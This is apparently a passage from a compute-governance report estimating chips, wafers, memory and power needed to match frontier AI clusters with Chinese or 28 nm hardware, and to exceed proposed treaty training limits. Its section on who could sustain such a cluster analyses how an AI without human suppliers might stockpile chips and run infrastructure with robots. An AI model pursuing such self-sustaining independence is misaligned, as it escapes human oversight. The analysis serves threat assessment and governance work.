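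Much of the power gap between the CloudMatrix and the NVL72 comes from Nvidia's improvements since the H100 and has little to do with Huawei's older process. An H100 needs 1.4 kW including its share of a standard Nvidia server, so the CloudMatrix uses only about 1.3 times as much power as H100 servers for the same peak throughput.

The CloudMatrix is an established product. According to Lockwood, Huawei said it had deployed more than 1,000 of the underlying systems by September 2026, up from about 300 a year earlier.

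### The Horinger site

Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* (2026) dates the start of land clearing to October 2023. The first AI building was running 20 months later, and the site reached its present size after another 14 months:

| Date | AI buildings running | Compute | IT power | Estimated capital cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| June 2025 | 1 | 19,000 H100e | 42 MW | $1.6 billion |
| May 2026 | 2 | 41,000 H100e | 87 MW | $3.3 billion |
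| August 2026 | 3 | 81,000 H100e | 170 MW | $6.4 billion |
| December 2026 (expected) | 4 | 104,000 H100e | 216 MW | $8.2 billion |
| February 2028 (expected) | 5 | 141,000 H100e | 351 MW | $13.3 billion |

*What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap* (Cottier and Bye, 2026) estimates that Horinger's three running buildings hold about 105,000 Ascend 910C chips and 8,000 older 910B chips. Horinger is probably one of the largest AI data centers in China, but Colossus 2 has about 14 times its computing capacity.

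At Horinger's rate of 2.1 kW per H100e (170 MW ÷ 81,000), matching Colossus 2 would take 2.3 GW and about 1.4 million 910Cs. Cottier and Bye cite Epoch AI's estimates that Huawei had sold 907,000 910Cs and 600,000 910Bs by the end of March 2026. Together those chips come to about 0.9 million H100e, so even a cluster containing all of them would fall short of Colossus 2.

The 2.1 kW figure is modelled, and nobody has measured it. Cottier and Bye estimated from the cooling equipment in satellite images that four buildings could support 286 MW. Epoch AI's entry counts about 76% of that, the reported share of racks in use in the surrounding district. Cottier and Bye inferred the type of chip from Huawei's sales at the time each building opened. Their 90% confidence interval for the compute is 36,000 to 141,000 H100e. If the power estimate were exact, this range would imply 1.2 to 4.7 kW per H100e.

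Epoch AI's *VNET Bayin Ulanqab* (2026) gives a slightly lower figure for another campus in Inner Mongolia, which ByteDance may use. It estimates 123,000 H100e on 221 MW, or 1.8 kW per H100e. Epoch AI thinks this site also uses the 910C, so the difference probably comes from the modelling. The CloudMatrix provides a more direct check. Its 1.8 kW covers only the system itself, and adding Epoch AI's usual 14% for the other IT equipment in a data center brings the figure to 2.1 kW.

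The cost estimate is much weaker evidence. Epoch AI assumes $38 billion per gigawatt of IT power whatever the hardware, so a site with inefficient chips looks expensive for its compute. That assumption puts Horinger's servers and network at about $4.4 billion. Lockwood lists a price of $8.2 million for a CloudMatrix-type system, so 105,000 of the chips (273 systems) would cost about $2.2 billion.

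Horinger's next building may be less efficient. Epoch AI expects it to use Huawei's newer Ascend 950 and to add 37,000 H100e with 135 MW, or about 3.6 kW per H100e. Some of that power may be spare capacity in the building, but the chip itself also appears less efficient than the 910C by this measure. A 950 card performs 804 trillion 8-bit operations per second on up to 600 W, according to Lockwood. Matching an H100 would therefore take up to 1.5 kW for the cards alone, compared with 0.9 kW for 910C chips. The 950 does better in 4-bit arithmetic, which the H100e measure leaves out.

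### How much of the peak operators obtain

All these comparisons use peak throughput, and Huawei's chips seem to fall further short of their peak in practice than Nvidia's do. A 910C's specified throughput is 76% of an H100's, but DeepSeek, a Chinese AI developer, reportedly obtained about 60% in its own tests. At 60%, a builder would need about 1.3 times as many 910Cs as the specifications suggest (76 ÷ 60). Epoch AI attributes such shortfalls mainly to Huawei's software, which is much less mature than Nvidia's.

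Training has been harder than inference. When DeepSeek tried to train its R2 model on Ascend chips, it couldn't complete a run even with Huawei's engineers on site, and it went back to Nvidia. DeepSeek now plans to install at least 160,000 Ascend 950DT chips in Inner Mongolia, but only for inference, according to TechNode (2026). At the chip's top specification, they would provide about 84,000 H100e of compute, roughly as much as the Horinger cluster.

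Other developers report more success. Channel Insider's *DeepSeek Eyes 160,000 Huawei Chips for China AI Data Center* mentions a model that the delivery company Meituan says it trained on 50,000 domestic chips. Z.ai, another Chinese developer, released GLM-5.2 in June 2026, reportedly after training it entirely on Ascend chips. The model topped the rankings of open-weight models within a week. Weaker chips can therefore train a competitive model once the software works, though 50,000 chips is far fewer than the 47 million in the training-chip case.

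Z.ai may also have the largest site of this kind. Tom's Hardware's *Z.ai powers up a 1-gigawatt AI data center* repeats a Bloomberg report that the company has finished a 1 GW data center for Chinese chips and switched on part of it. The report relies on one unnamed source, who didn't name the chip supplier. If the full gigawatt went to IT equipment at Horinger's efficiency, the site would have about 480,000 H100e, less than half of Colossus 2's compute, while using slightly more power.

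### The 14 nm DF1000

A newer AI accelerator, the DF1000, is made on a 14 nm process, which is closer to 28 nm. The Shanghai start-up Dongfang Suanxin, also known as DFSX or Orient Computing, unveiled it in July 2026. The company says the chip has a peak speed of 520 trillion 16-bit operations per second and a memory bandwidth of 6.4 TB/s. TrendForce's *China’s Dongfang Suanxin Unveils HBM-Free 14nm AI Chip* (2026) reports the company's claim that this bandwidth exceeds that of Nvidia's H200, a successor to the H100.

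The bandwidth comes from stacking compute and memory dies. Live in the Future, drawing on a Wall Street Journal report, describes 14 nm compute dies bonded to 18 nm memory dies in one package. Bonding the dies face to face allows many more connections than placing memory beside the processor, and the connections are very short, so data travels faster and with less energy. Mujtaba (2026), in *China Develops Its First 3.5D "Infinity Chiplet" & 3D DRAM Tech*, reports that the company makes the chip entirely with a Chinese supply chain.

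If the specifications are right, 1.9 DF1000s would match an H100 in 16-bit arithmetic (989 ÷ 520), and 2.1 million would match the reference cluster. The chip would be about four times as fast as Nvidia's V100 of 2017, which was made on a slightly newer 12 nm process. It would also come close to the 590 trillion operations per second that Galileo reaches in simulation. That makes Galileo's throughput seem less far-fetched, although the DF1000's figures come from its maker.

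The headline specifications leave out power, so the chip's efficiency is unknown. To match the CloudMatrix's efficiency, it would have to draw no more than about 970 W (520 trillion operations per second × 1.9 picojoules per operation), including its share of the server and network. At the V100's efficiency, the chip alone would draw about 1,250 W. So a 14 nm cluster could easily need more power than Huawei's 7 nm ones, despite the fast memory.

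The company has also announced larger products around the chip. Electronics For You lists accelerator modules, "supernodes" that join many chips, and ready-made appliances. Two successors should follow, one by the end of 2026 and one in 2027. The announcements give no throughput or reliability figures from a working cluster.

### From 7 nm to 28 nm

The table compares the systems with the three 28 nm estimates. Power per H100e measures energy per unit of work, because every row assumes the same peak throughput.

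| System | Process | Power per H100e | Relative to Colossus 2 | IT power for the reference cluster | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GB200 NVL72 | 5 nm-class | 0.74 kW | 0.9 | 0.8 GW | Published ratios, one rack |
| Colossus 2 | 5 nm-class | 0.86 kW | 1 | 0.95 GW | Site estimate |
| CloudMatrix 384 | 7 nm | 1.8 kW | 2.1 | 2.0 GW | Peak power of one system |
| VNET Bayin Ulanqab | 7 nm | 1.8 kW | 2.1 | 2.0 GW | Satellite images and chip model |
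| Horinger | 7 nm | 2.1 kW | 2.4 | 2.3 GW | Satellite images and chip model |
| DF1000 | 14 nm | unknown | unknown | unknown | Company specifications |
| Integer case | 28 nm | 4.7 kW | 5.5 | 5.2 GW | Real chip, inference only |
| Training-chip case | 28 nm | 20 kW | 23 | 22 GW | 16 nm chip moved to 28 nm |
| Graphics-chip case | 28 nm | 81 kW | 94 | 89 GW | Real chip |

Power per H100e rises as the process gets older, but the three 28 nm rows differ by a factor of 17. A line through the 5 nm and 7 nm systems can't show which of the three to expect, and it would partly reflect differences in design. The A100 and the Ascend 910C are both 7 nm chips, but matching an H100's 16-bit throughput takes 1.3 kW with A100s and 0.9 kW with 910Cs, counting only the chips.

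A safer method is to take one design and multiply its power by an estimate of how much more energy the older process uses. Ganti and Xu's model implies that 28 nm takes 1.5 times the energy of 7 nm, while Khan and Mann's implies 9.6 times. Multiplying Horinger's 2.1 kW by these factors gives 3.2 to 20 kW per H100e, or 3.5 to 22 GW for the reference cluster. Google's engineers found that arithmetic takes up to 4.3 times as much energy at 45 nm as at 7 nm, a factor that would give 9.9 GW. The factor for 28 nm should be lower, so a modern design could plausibly need less than half the 22 GW in the training-chip case.

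The Ascend design would need far more silicon, though. Lockwood gives the 910C about 53 billion transistors. At the density of the K80's 28 nm die, they would cover about 4,200 mm², and the largest printable die is about 850 mm². Huawei joins two compute dies in each package, and a 28 nm copy would need at least five dies. Moving data the extra distance between them would take energy that no estimate for a single circuit includes. At the yields assumed earlier, the whole cluster would take about 210,000 wafers if the clock speed stayed the same, or 420,000 if it halved.

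Connecting more chips also makes the network worse. Huawei's CloudMatrix gives every chip nearly full bandwidth to every other, but it has only 384 chips. Huawei's next system, the Atlas 950 SuperPoD, links up to 8,192, and Epoch AI reports that Huawei can't keep the same kind of network at that size. Neighbouring chips have the best connections, while traffic between distant ones crosses shared links that may be congested. In the training-chip case, matching one Nvidia NVL72 rack would take about 7,800 chips (180×10^15 ÷ 23×10^12), so a 28 nm builder would face the SuperPoD's network problem even at the scale of one rack. Matching Colossus 2 would take the equivalent of about 6,000 such racks.

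Huawei's clusters also have modern memory. According to Patel and colleagues, the CloudMatrix has 2.1 times the NVL72's total memory bandwidth, so it avoids the performance loss that slow memory would cause on Google's first TPU. A builder with 28 nm logic but no high-bandwidth memory would get much less from the same approach.

### Where the dies came from

Many of the chips in these clusters were made partly outside China. RAND's *China's AI Models Are Closing the Gap* (2025) reports that Huawei obtained about 3 million 7 nm dies from TSMC through a Chinese proxy company, in breach of US export controls. RAND estimates that the dies have the combined computing power of about 1 million H100s, nearly the size of the reference cluster. Patel and colleagues identify the proxy as Sophgo and value the wafers at about $500 million.

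The physical evidence favours TSMC as the maker of the 910C's dies, at least for chips produced up to early 2025, although Lockwood lists SMIC, China's largest chip foundry. Patel and colleagues report that the US government, the analysis firm TechInsights and others examined 910B and 910C chips and found TSMC dies in every one. Epoch AI also cites a teardown that found memory from the South Korean firms Samsung and SK Hynix in a 910C. CloudMatrix and Horinger are therefore much better evidence of what good engineering can achieve with foreign chips and memory than of what a builder could do without foreign suppliers.

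The Ascend 950 depends far more on SMIC, and its design differs as a result. Huawei reduced the compute dies from about 665 mm² to about 400 mm², and Epoch AI thinks the goal was to improve yield. At 0.5 defects per cm², the Poisson formula gives a yield of about 4% for the larger die and 14% for the smaller one. The smaller dies make the chip practical to manufacture, but each 950 has only about half of an H100's 8-bit throughput, so a cluster needs more of them. SMIC still relies on American, Dutch and Japanese machines.

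## Whether the wafers, memory and electricity could be sustained

One large 28 nm fab could make all the accelerators for the integer case in about three and a half months, and those for the training-chip case in a year and a half. Electricity would be much harder to supply. Including cooling, the two clusters would need about 7.3 GW and 30 GW, costing $5 billion and $21 billion a year at 8 cents per kilowatt-hour. Fast memory is also scarce and limits Huawei's output today. Totals without a named source are this report's own calculations.

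### Wafers and fab-months

TSMC is still a very large maker of 28 nm chips, though it is leaving the business. TrendForce's *TSMC Reportedly Cuts 28nm Output by Over 25% Since Early 2026* (2026) cites supply-chain sources who say TSMC's 28 nm output fell from about 200,000 wafers a month to 150,000 by June. TSMC is converting its main 28 nm plant to a 4 nm process. Chinese companies are expanding their production. TrendForce also describes a new 28 and 40 nm line at the foundry Nexchip that should make 55,000 wafers a month and cost 35.5 billion yuan, or about $5 billion at 7 yuan to the dollar.

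National totals usually combine 28 nm with other processes. The OECD, in *The chip landscape*, estimates monthly capacity for logic chips at 20 nm and older, as of September 2025. It counts 8-inch wafers, which SMIC's *Announcement of 2026 Interim Results* (2026) converts at the usual rate of 2.25 to one 12-inch (300 mm) wafer. At that rate, China can make 1.9 million 12-inch wafers a month, Taiwan 1.1 million and Japan 0.55 million. These are upper limits for 28 nm, because they include much older processes and count a fab's whole capacity even if it also makes other kinds of chip. Liang, in *China's 28nm foundry capacity to hit 31% by 2027*, forecasts China's share for 28 nm alone.

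HWCooling's estimate for a 28 nm wafer was $3,000 in 2014. AnySilicon's *SMIC Q2 2026 Revenue Surpasses $3 Billion* reports sales of $3.006 billion on 2.869 million 8-inch equivalents, or about $2,400 per 12-inch wafer. UMC is a Taiwanese foundry that makes only mature and intermediate chips. StatementDog's transcript of its results call, *聯華電子 (UMC) 2026 Q2 法說會逐字稿*, gives revenue of NT$68.7 billion on 1.13 million 12-inch equivalents for the same quarter, or about $1,900 per wafer at the exchange rate in Tom's Hardware's *The trailing edge foundry roadmap examined*. Both averages mix many processes, so $3,000 is a reasonable and slightly cautious price for 28 nm.

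| | Integer case | Training-chip case | Graphics-chip case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wafers, accelerators only | 190,000 | 1 million | 7 million |
| Months of work for Nexchip's new line | 3.5 | 18 | 127 |
| Months of TSMC's 28 nm output in June 2026 | 1.3 | 6.7 | 47 |
| Share of one month's Chinese capacity, 20 nm and older | 10% | 53% | 370% |
| Share of a year's world wafer demand, all chips | 0.2% | 1% | 7% |
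| Cost at $3,000 per wafer | $0.6 billion | $3 billion | $21 billion |

The figure for world demand, 8.7 million 12-inch equivalents a month in 2025, comes from Yole Group's *The global race for semiconductor manufacturing dominance*.

Slow memory could raise the integer case to 850,000 wafers, which would take Nexchip's line 15 months to make. Slow networks could raise the training-chip case to 4 million wafers, which would take the same line six years.

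### Are wafers really the lesser obstacle?

A new customer can use only a fab's spare capacity. Yole Group found that foundries used 73% of their capacity in 2025, and expects 70% to 75% in the coming years. Mature-node foundries were much busier in 2026. SMIC used 93.7% of its capacity in the second quarter and UMC used 85%, and 财联社's *多家晶圆代工厂，酝酿涨价* (2026) reports that UMC expected to pass 90% in the third. AI is a large part of the reason, because every AI processor needs many power-management and control chips made on old processes.

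Prices are rising as a result. The foundry Powerchip reportedly plans a 40% increase. *晶圆代工业，集体涨涨涨* (丰, 2026) reports that TSMC will charge up to 10% more for 28 nm in 2027. *Mature-node chip scramble may persist through 2028* (Liu, 2026) reports that chip designers expect the shortage to outlast the one that followed the COVID-19 pandemic.

Even so, the spare capacity is large compared with the integer case. UMC's shipments imply a capacity of about 440,000 wafers a month (1.13 million ÷ 3 ÷ 0.85), of which 44,000 would be idle at 90% utilization. SMIC's capacity is about 490,000, with 31,000 idle. If all this idle capacity could make 28 nm chips, it would supply the integer case in two and a half months and the training-chip case in 13. Some of it can't, because both companies also run older lines. But over half a year, TSMC cut its 28 nm output by 50,000 wafers a month. That output alone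 could have supplied the integer case in under four months.

A buyer could also outbid other customers. Paying double for 190,000 wafers would add $0.6 billion, which is little compared with the cost of the buildings and power supply. So wafers are the smaller obstacle in the integer case for anyone who can place an order, and probably in the training-chip case for a buyer willing to wait.

The finding is weaker for a builder who has to build a fab first. A line like Nexchip's costs about as much as one year's electricity for the integer case, and it can't produce working chips as soon as the machines arrive. SMIC makes a small trial batch of each new product, then improves the yield in a stage it calls risk production before it begins mass production. Processors for the host servers would raise the integer case to 470,000 wafers, or eight and a half months of Nexchip's output if its line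 could make those processors.

More capacity is coming, mostly in China. I-Connect007's *Capacity Cuts and Surging Demand for AI Power ICs* attributes nearly 70% of the growth in 12-inch mature-node capacity to Chinese foundries. The planned and unfinished Chinese fabs listed by the OECD would add up to 360,000 wafers a month for logic at 20 nm and older.

### Packages, boards and servers

The table assumes four chips per server in the first two cases and eight K80 dies per server in the third, as in Google's machines. It also assumes world output of roughly 15 million servers a year.

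| | Integer case | Training-chip case | Graphics-chip case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accelerator dies | 24 million | 47 million | 390 million |
| Accelerator boards | 24 million | 12 million | 195 million |
| Servers | 6 million | 12 million | 49 million |
| Years of world server output | 0.4 | 0.8 | 3.3 |
| Racks at 11 kW | 470,000 | 2 million | 8.1 million |

Epoch AI expects Nvidia, the world's leading supplier, to produce 5.9 million AI chips in 2026. Even the integer case takes four times that many packages. A TPU package is much simpler because it has no high-bandwidth memory. Ordinary packaging plants could do the work, but they are busy too. *AI strains mature-node and packaging capacity* (Chen, 2026) reports that packaging companies are raising prices as shortages spread.

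Building 6 million servers would take up two-fifths of the world's assembly capacity for a year, or a seventh of it for three years. That seems possible for a government that can direct its electronics industry, but building 49 million servers does not.

The integer case uses ordinary memory. Each TPU has 8 GB, which would take four modern 2 GB chips, so the cluster would need about 95 million chips. At an assumed 800 working chips per wafer, that is about 120,000 wafers. *Huawei Ascend Production Ramp* (Patel, Kourabi and colleagues, 2025) puts the output of CXMT, China's largest maker of this kind of memory, at about 250,000 wafers a month. Two weeks of its production would be enough, although memory of every kind has become harder to buy as manufacturers switch to supplying AI.

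A 28 nm cluster that used high-bandwidth memory would need far more of it than China has managed to import. If each chip in the training-chip case had a single stack, the cluster would need 47 million stacks. A cluster of 28 nm versions of the simulated Galileo chip, with four stacks each, would need 34 million. Matching the reference cluster with Huawei's 7 nm Ascend 910C would take 11 million (1.4 million chips with eight stacks each), which is nearly as many as China has imported.

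### How memory limits Huawei

Huawei can get more processor dies than it has memory for. Patel and colleagues estimated that SMIC could make 45,000 wafers a month at 7 nm and below by the end of 2025, and that producing millions of Ascend dies a month would take at most 20,000 of those wafers. Huawei could make more than 5 million 910Cs in 2026 if it had memory for every die, but they expected about 300,000 with Chinese memory alone.

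Huawei has so far relied mostly on imported high-bandwidth memory. By the same estimate, China bought 13 million stacks from abroad, enough for 1.6 million 910Cs. Samsung shipped 7 million of those stacks in the month between the announcement of US controls in December 2024 and their enforcement.

Huawei's actual output in 2026 looks much better than that forecast. Epoch AI estimates 1.5 million chips, divided by their source of memory:

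| Ascend model | Memory | Chips in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 950PR | Slower non-HBM memory, probably Chinese | 750,000 |
| 910C | Stockpiled or smuggled foreign HBM | 430,000 |
| 950DT | Chinese HBM | 240,000 |
| 950DT | Smuggled HBM | 80,000 |

The two estimates agree closely about Chinese HBM. They differ mostly because Huawei decided to put slower memory in half its chips, and Patel and colleagues had dismissed that memory as unsuitable for leading language models. The 950PR has 1.6 TB/s of memory bandwidth, against 4 TB/s for the 950DT. Huawei sells the 950PR for processing prompts, where bandwidth matters less.

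All 1.5 million chips together equal 880,000 H100e, or 80% of the reference cluster. Epoch AI expects the foreign stockpile to run out during 2026. It thinks CXMT and a smaller Chinese firm, XMC, could by 2028 supply enough HBM for around 1 million H100e a year, so Huawei could then fill roughly one such cluster a year without imports. For comparison, Nvidia's output in 2026 is about 23 million H100e.

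Huawei would therefore gain nothing by moving its designs to 28 nm, because it already has 7 nm wafers and would still lack the memory it needs. Only a builder without a 7 nm fab would benefit from the older process.

Such a builder would do better to follow the 950PR's example and avoid HBM. In the training-chip case, 43 chips replace one H100, so each needs about 78 GB/s of memory bandwidth to match it (3,350 GB/s ÷ 43). Two ordinary DDR5 server modules per chip would supply about 100 GB/s. The cluster would need 94 million modules, enough for roughly 6 million servers with 16 modules each. That is a huge order, but several companies make these modules, and training can usually manage with less bandwidth.

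### Power and its cost

The yearly figures below assume that the cluster runs at full power all the time, with a PUE of 1.4 and electricity at 8 cents per kilowatt-hour.

| | IT power | With cooling | Energy per year | Cost per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Colossus 2 (reference) | 0.95 GW | 1.3 GW | 12 TWh | $0.9 billion |
| Integer case | 5.2 GW | 7.3 GW | 64 TWh | $5.1 billion |
| Integer case, limited by the TPU's memory | 24 GW | 34 GW | 290 TWh | $24 billion |
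| Training-chip case | 22 GW | 30 GW | 260 TWh | $21 billion |
| Graphics-chip case | 89 GW | 125 GW | 1,100 TWh | $88 billion |

Real electricity bills would be somewhat lower because AI data centers typically draw 60% to 80% of their capacity on average, according to Epoch AI. The graphics-chip row includes the servers' electricity, while the K80 dies alone would draw 58 GW, or 81 GW with cooling.

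The 99 data centers that Epoch AI tracks have a combined IT power of 15.7 GW. The integer case would need a third of that, the training-chip case 1.4 times as much and the graphics-chip case nearly six times as much. For comparison, New York City's peak electricity demand is 11 GW.

*Trends in AI Supercomputers* (Pilz, Sanders and colleagues, 2025) compares 9 GW to the output of nine nuclear reactors and notes that no existing industrial site uses that much. By that measure, the integer case would need seven or eight reactors and could just about be a single record-breaking site. The training-chip case would need 30 reactors and would have to be spread over many sites. Even at full output, the world's largest power station, China's 22.5 GW Three Gorges Dam, couldn't run the training-chip case alone.

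The loads are less extreme relative to a large country's whole grid. China generates roughly 10,000 TWh a year and the United States roughly 4,400 TWh. The integer case would use 0.6% of China's electricity or 1.5% of America's, and the training-chip case would use 2.6% or 6%. The training-chip case would take nearly all of the roughly 300 TWh that Britain uses each year.

The fabs would add very little to the electricity demand. If a 28 nm wafer takes 1,000 kWh to make, a figure that could easily be off by a factor of two, the million wafers in the training-chip case would take 1 TWh. The finished cluster would use that much in about a day and a half.

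Buildings, transformers and cooling equipment would cost far more than the wafers. Epoch AI's estimates for Huawei's Horinger site imply a cost of about $2 billion for everything except servers and network, or $12 billion per gigawatt of IT power. At that rate, the integer case would cost about $60 billion and the training-chip case about $260 billion, excluding servers and power stations. The wafers would cost $0.6 billion and $3 billion respectively. Halls for low-density racks might be cheaper, but they would have to be much cheaper to bring facility costs close to wafer costs.

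### How long it would take to build

Huawei took 34 months to bring Horinger to 170 MW. SpaceXAI has built much faster. Its first Colossus site needed about 300 MW in March 2025, seven months after launch, according to Pilz and colleagues. The integer case equals about 30 Horingers and the training-chip case about 130, so a builder would have to work on many sites at once.

Power stations can take longer to build than data centers. The newest large American reactors, two 1.1 GW units at the Vogtle plant in Georgia, each took about ten years from first concrete to commercial operation. The Three Gorges Dam had all its main turbines running in 2012, nearly 18 years after construction began.

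Solar power is much quicker to install, and China added more than 270 GW in 2024. Panels there average about an eighth of their rated power over the year, so supplying a constant 30 GW would take around 240 GW of panels, plus enough storage to last through the night and cloudy weeks. A country building at China's 2024 pace could power the training-chip case within a few years, but it would have to divert nearly a year's worth of new panels from other uses.

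### Keeping it running

Replacing failed chips takes far fewer wafers than building the cluster. At the rate Meta measured on 32,000 GPUs, about 8% of the chips would need replacing each year if every hardware fault destroyed one (8,760 hours in a year ÷ 83,000 hours between interruptions × the 78% that hardware caused). Many of these faults are in cables, memory or other parts, so this probably overstates the number of dead accelerators. But chips also wear out, which raises the number to replace. If they last six years, the middle of AI Impacts' range, a sixth of them need replacing each year.

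| | Integer case | Training-chip case | Graphics-chip case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Replacement chips per year at 8% | 2 million | 3.9 million | 32 million |
| Wafers per month at 8% | 1,300 | 7,000 | 48,000 |
| Replacement chips per year with a six-year life | 4 million | 7.8 million | 65 million |
| Wafers per month with a six-year life | 2,600 | 14,000 | 97,000 |

One line like Nexchip's could sustain the integer case with 5% of its output and the training-chip case with about a quarter. It couldn't sustain the graphics-chip case if the chips lasted only six years.

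Technicians would also have to find and replace the broken parts. At Meta's rate, the integer case would have about 5,400 hardware faults a day and the training-chip case about 10,600. If each technician could handle 20 faults a day, the integer case would need 270 technicians on duty and the training-chip case 530, which is a modest workforce for sites of this size.

An operator could also let the cluster shrink by not replacing failed chips. If 8% of the working chips failed each year, 78% would still work after three years and about half after eight. The failures would do little harm to inference beyond reducing its capacity.

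### A target that keeps moving

The leading sites keep growing while the builder works. Epoch AI now lists Colossus 2 at 1,246 MW and 1.475 million H100e, a third more compute than the 1.1 million assumed in every total above. In the integer case, matching the new figure would require about 32 million TPUs and 7 GW of IT power.

The estimate that a three-year project would finish with a thirty-sixth of the leader's compute assumes that the leader's compute doubles every seven months. Across Epoch AI's full range of growth rates, the share could be anywhere from a twelfth to less than a hundredth. Pilz and colleagues found slower growth in their data for 2019 to 2025, with compute doubling every nine months, which would leave the builder with about a sixteenth.

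Sizing the cluster to match a future leading site doesn't help. On the seven-month trend, matching the leading site of late 2029 would take 6.8 million wafers and 190 GW of IT power in the integer case, and 36 million wafers and 790 GW in the training-chip case. No country could supply 790 GW, and 190 GW is more than ten times the combined capacity of all the data centers in Epoch AI's list.

The trend may not last, because the leaders also need electricity. Pilz and colleagues projected that the top system of mid-2030 would need 9 GW, and thought power would be the main constraint on building one that large. That system would have about 18 times the reference cluster's compute (2×10^22 operations per second in 16-bit arithmetic, against 1.1×10^21). The integer case would use almost as much power to match a site from 2026.

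### Who could sustain it

A large industrial state could build and sustain the cluster in the integer case. China has the fabs, memory makers and server factories, and the cluster would use a small share of its electricity. China could probably also manage the training-chip case if it made the project a national priority and spent several hundred billion dollars. But a state with those resources would get more for the same money by using its 7 nm fabs, as China does. The graphics-chip case would be a poor use of resources for any state.

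A smaller country or a rich company could buy the wafers for the integer case, but it would struggle to secure 7.3 GW of power. A small group could not afford the full cluster, however cheap the chips were, because the buildings would cost tens of billions of dollars and the electricity $5 billion a year.

An AI without human suppliers would have the fewest options. Cutting a fab's output to a twentieth of normal would not reduce the difficulty in proportion, because making even one wafer requires every machine, chemical and spare part in the process. A 28 nm fab doesn't need EUV, but the OECD notes that processes at 40 nm and below still depend on immersion lithography, which projects the pattern through a film of water. SMIC buys its equipment, parts, materials and software from outside companies, and an AI would have to replace all of these suppliers or rely on what they left behind.

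Stockpiling is a more plausible route. At the 8% failure rate, ten years of spares for the integer case would take about 156,000 extra wafers, which Nexchip's line could make in less than three months. An AI that had arranged for people to make those chips in advance could put off running a fab for years, if the stored chips kept well and machines could install them.

The AI couldn't stockpile electricity the way it could stockpile chips. Gas and coal plants need constant deliveries of fuel, and reactors need refuelling every year or two. Dams and solar panels need no fuel, but a 7.3 GW supply would still include thousands of transformers, switches and pumps that people now inspect and repair. The AI would need robots able to do that work from the first day without people, long before it ran out of spare chips.

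## How much hardware a smaller goal would need

A thousandth of Colossus 2's hardware may be enough to train one dangerous model, break a treaty or keep an existing AI system running, and at that scale 28 nm chips become a practical choice. In the training-chip case, a training run of 10^25 operations over 180 days would take about 70,000 chips, 1,500 wafers and 32 MW. Running one of the largest open-weight models, which anyone can download, would take about 35 kW on Google's first-generation TPUs. Totals without a named source are this report's own calculations.

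### From 100 to 100,000 H100e

| Target | Integer case | Training-chip case | Graphics-chip case |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 H100e | 2,150 chips, 17 wafers, 0.5 MW | 4,300 chips, 93 wafers, 2 MW | 35,000 dies, 630 wafers, 8 MW |
| 1,000 H100e | 21,500 chips, 170 wafers, 4.7 MW | 43,000 chips, 930 wafers, 20 MW | 350,000 dies, 6,300 wafers, 81 MW |
| 10,000 H100e | 215,000 chips, 1,700 wafers, 47 MW | 430,000 chips, 9,300 wafers, 200 MW | 3.5 million dies, 63,000 wafers, 810 MW |
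| 100,000 H100e | 2.2 million chips, 17,000 wafers, 470 MW | 4.3 million chips, 93,000 wafers, 2 GW | 35 million dies, 630,000 wafers, 8.1 GW |

The power figures include servers but not cooling. Without servers, the K80 dies for 1,000 H100e would draw 53 MW.

At 1,000 H100e, the wafers would cost little. Nexchip's new line could make the 930 wafers for the training-chip case in half a day, for about $3 million. Electricity, including cooling, would cost about $19 million a year, which a medium-sized company could pay. The builder would still have to design the chip, order photomasks and get the process to yield well. That work is much the same for 930 wafers as for a million. Using second-hand K80s would avoid this work but take four times as much power.

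Power limits the larger targets. New Carlisle, the AI site with the most IT power, has 1,037 MW. That much power would support about 220,000 H100e in the integer case, 52,000 in the training-chip case and 13,000 in the graphics-chip case.

### A training run of 10^25 operations

Suppose a developer wants to finish a run of 10^25 operations in 180 days, and the chips achieve 40% of their peak:

10^25 ÷ (180 × 86,400 seconds) = 6.4×10^17 operations per second

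6.4×10^17 ÷ 0.40 = 1.6×10^18 operations per second at peak

1.6×10^18 ÷ 989×10^12 = about 1,600 H100s

| | H100 | Training-chip case | K80 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chips or dies | 1,600 | 70,000 | 570,000 |
| Wafers at 28 nm | none | 1,500 | 10,000 |
| Power of the chips alone | 1.1 MW | not separated | 86 MW |
| IT power with servers | 2.3 MW | 32 MW | 130 MW |

The first TPU is missing because it can't train models.

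40% utilization is more plausible for this smaller run than for a full match of Colossus 2. With chips as slow as those in the training-chip case, slow network links start to reduce utilization at about 5×10^24 operations in three months, which is the pace of this run. At Meta's failure rates, one of the 70,000 chips would fail every 26 to 71 minutes, and Meta has trained on a cluster that had a failure every 18 minutes. The K80 cluster would have a failure every three to nine minutes, so its operator would need to divide it into groups that can fail separately.

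Patience also reduces the hardware. Over two years, the same run would need only 17,000 training chips and 8 MW.

The resulting model would be well behind the frontier. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) puts the largest training runs at probably more than 10^26 operations, and Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* reports that frontier training compute has grown fivefold a year since 2020. If the largest runs of 2025 used 10^26 operations and the trend continued, those of 2026 would use about 5×10^26, or 50 times as much as this example. Completing a run of that size in 180 days would require 3.5 million training chips, 76,000 wafers and 1.6 GW. Matching a frontier model would therefore require far less power than the 22 GW needed to match the largest cluster, but still more than any existing AI site has.

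### The limits in proposed treaties

Several proposed treaties would ban training runs above a fixed number of operations. The strictest comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which wants to halt work towards AI that far surpasses humans. Its proposal, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), would ban training runs above 10^24 operations and monitor those from 10^22. It would also ban using more than 10^23 operations to further train an existing model. Anyone with a cluster larger than 16 H100e would have to keep it in a monitored facility.

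*Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues, 2025) gives 10^25 operations as a possible initial ceiling. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) compares these limits with those in two other plans, *Keep the Future Human* (Aguirre, 2023) and *A Narrow Path* (Miotti and colleagues). Both plans would ban runs above 10^27 operations and license those above 10^25. They would also limit the speed of a cluster, to 10^20 operations per second in *Keep the Future Human* and 10^19 in *A Narrow Path*. In 16-bit arithmetic, those speeds are about 100,000 and 10,000 H100e.

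| Proposal | Training banned above | Training chips to reach the limit in 180 days | IT power |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scher and colleagues | 10^24 operations | 7,000 | 3.2 MW |
| Al Ramiah and colleagues | 10^25 operations | 70,000 | 32 MW |
| *A Narrow Path* and *Keep the Future Human* | 10^27 operations | 7 million | 3.2 GW |

A 28 nm cluster could therefore exceed the two lower limits with modest power, but exceeding the highest would require a national project.

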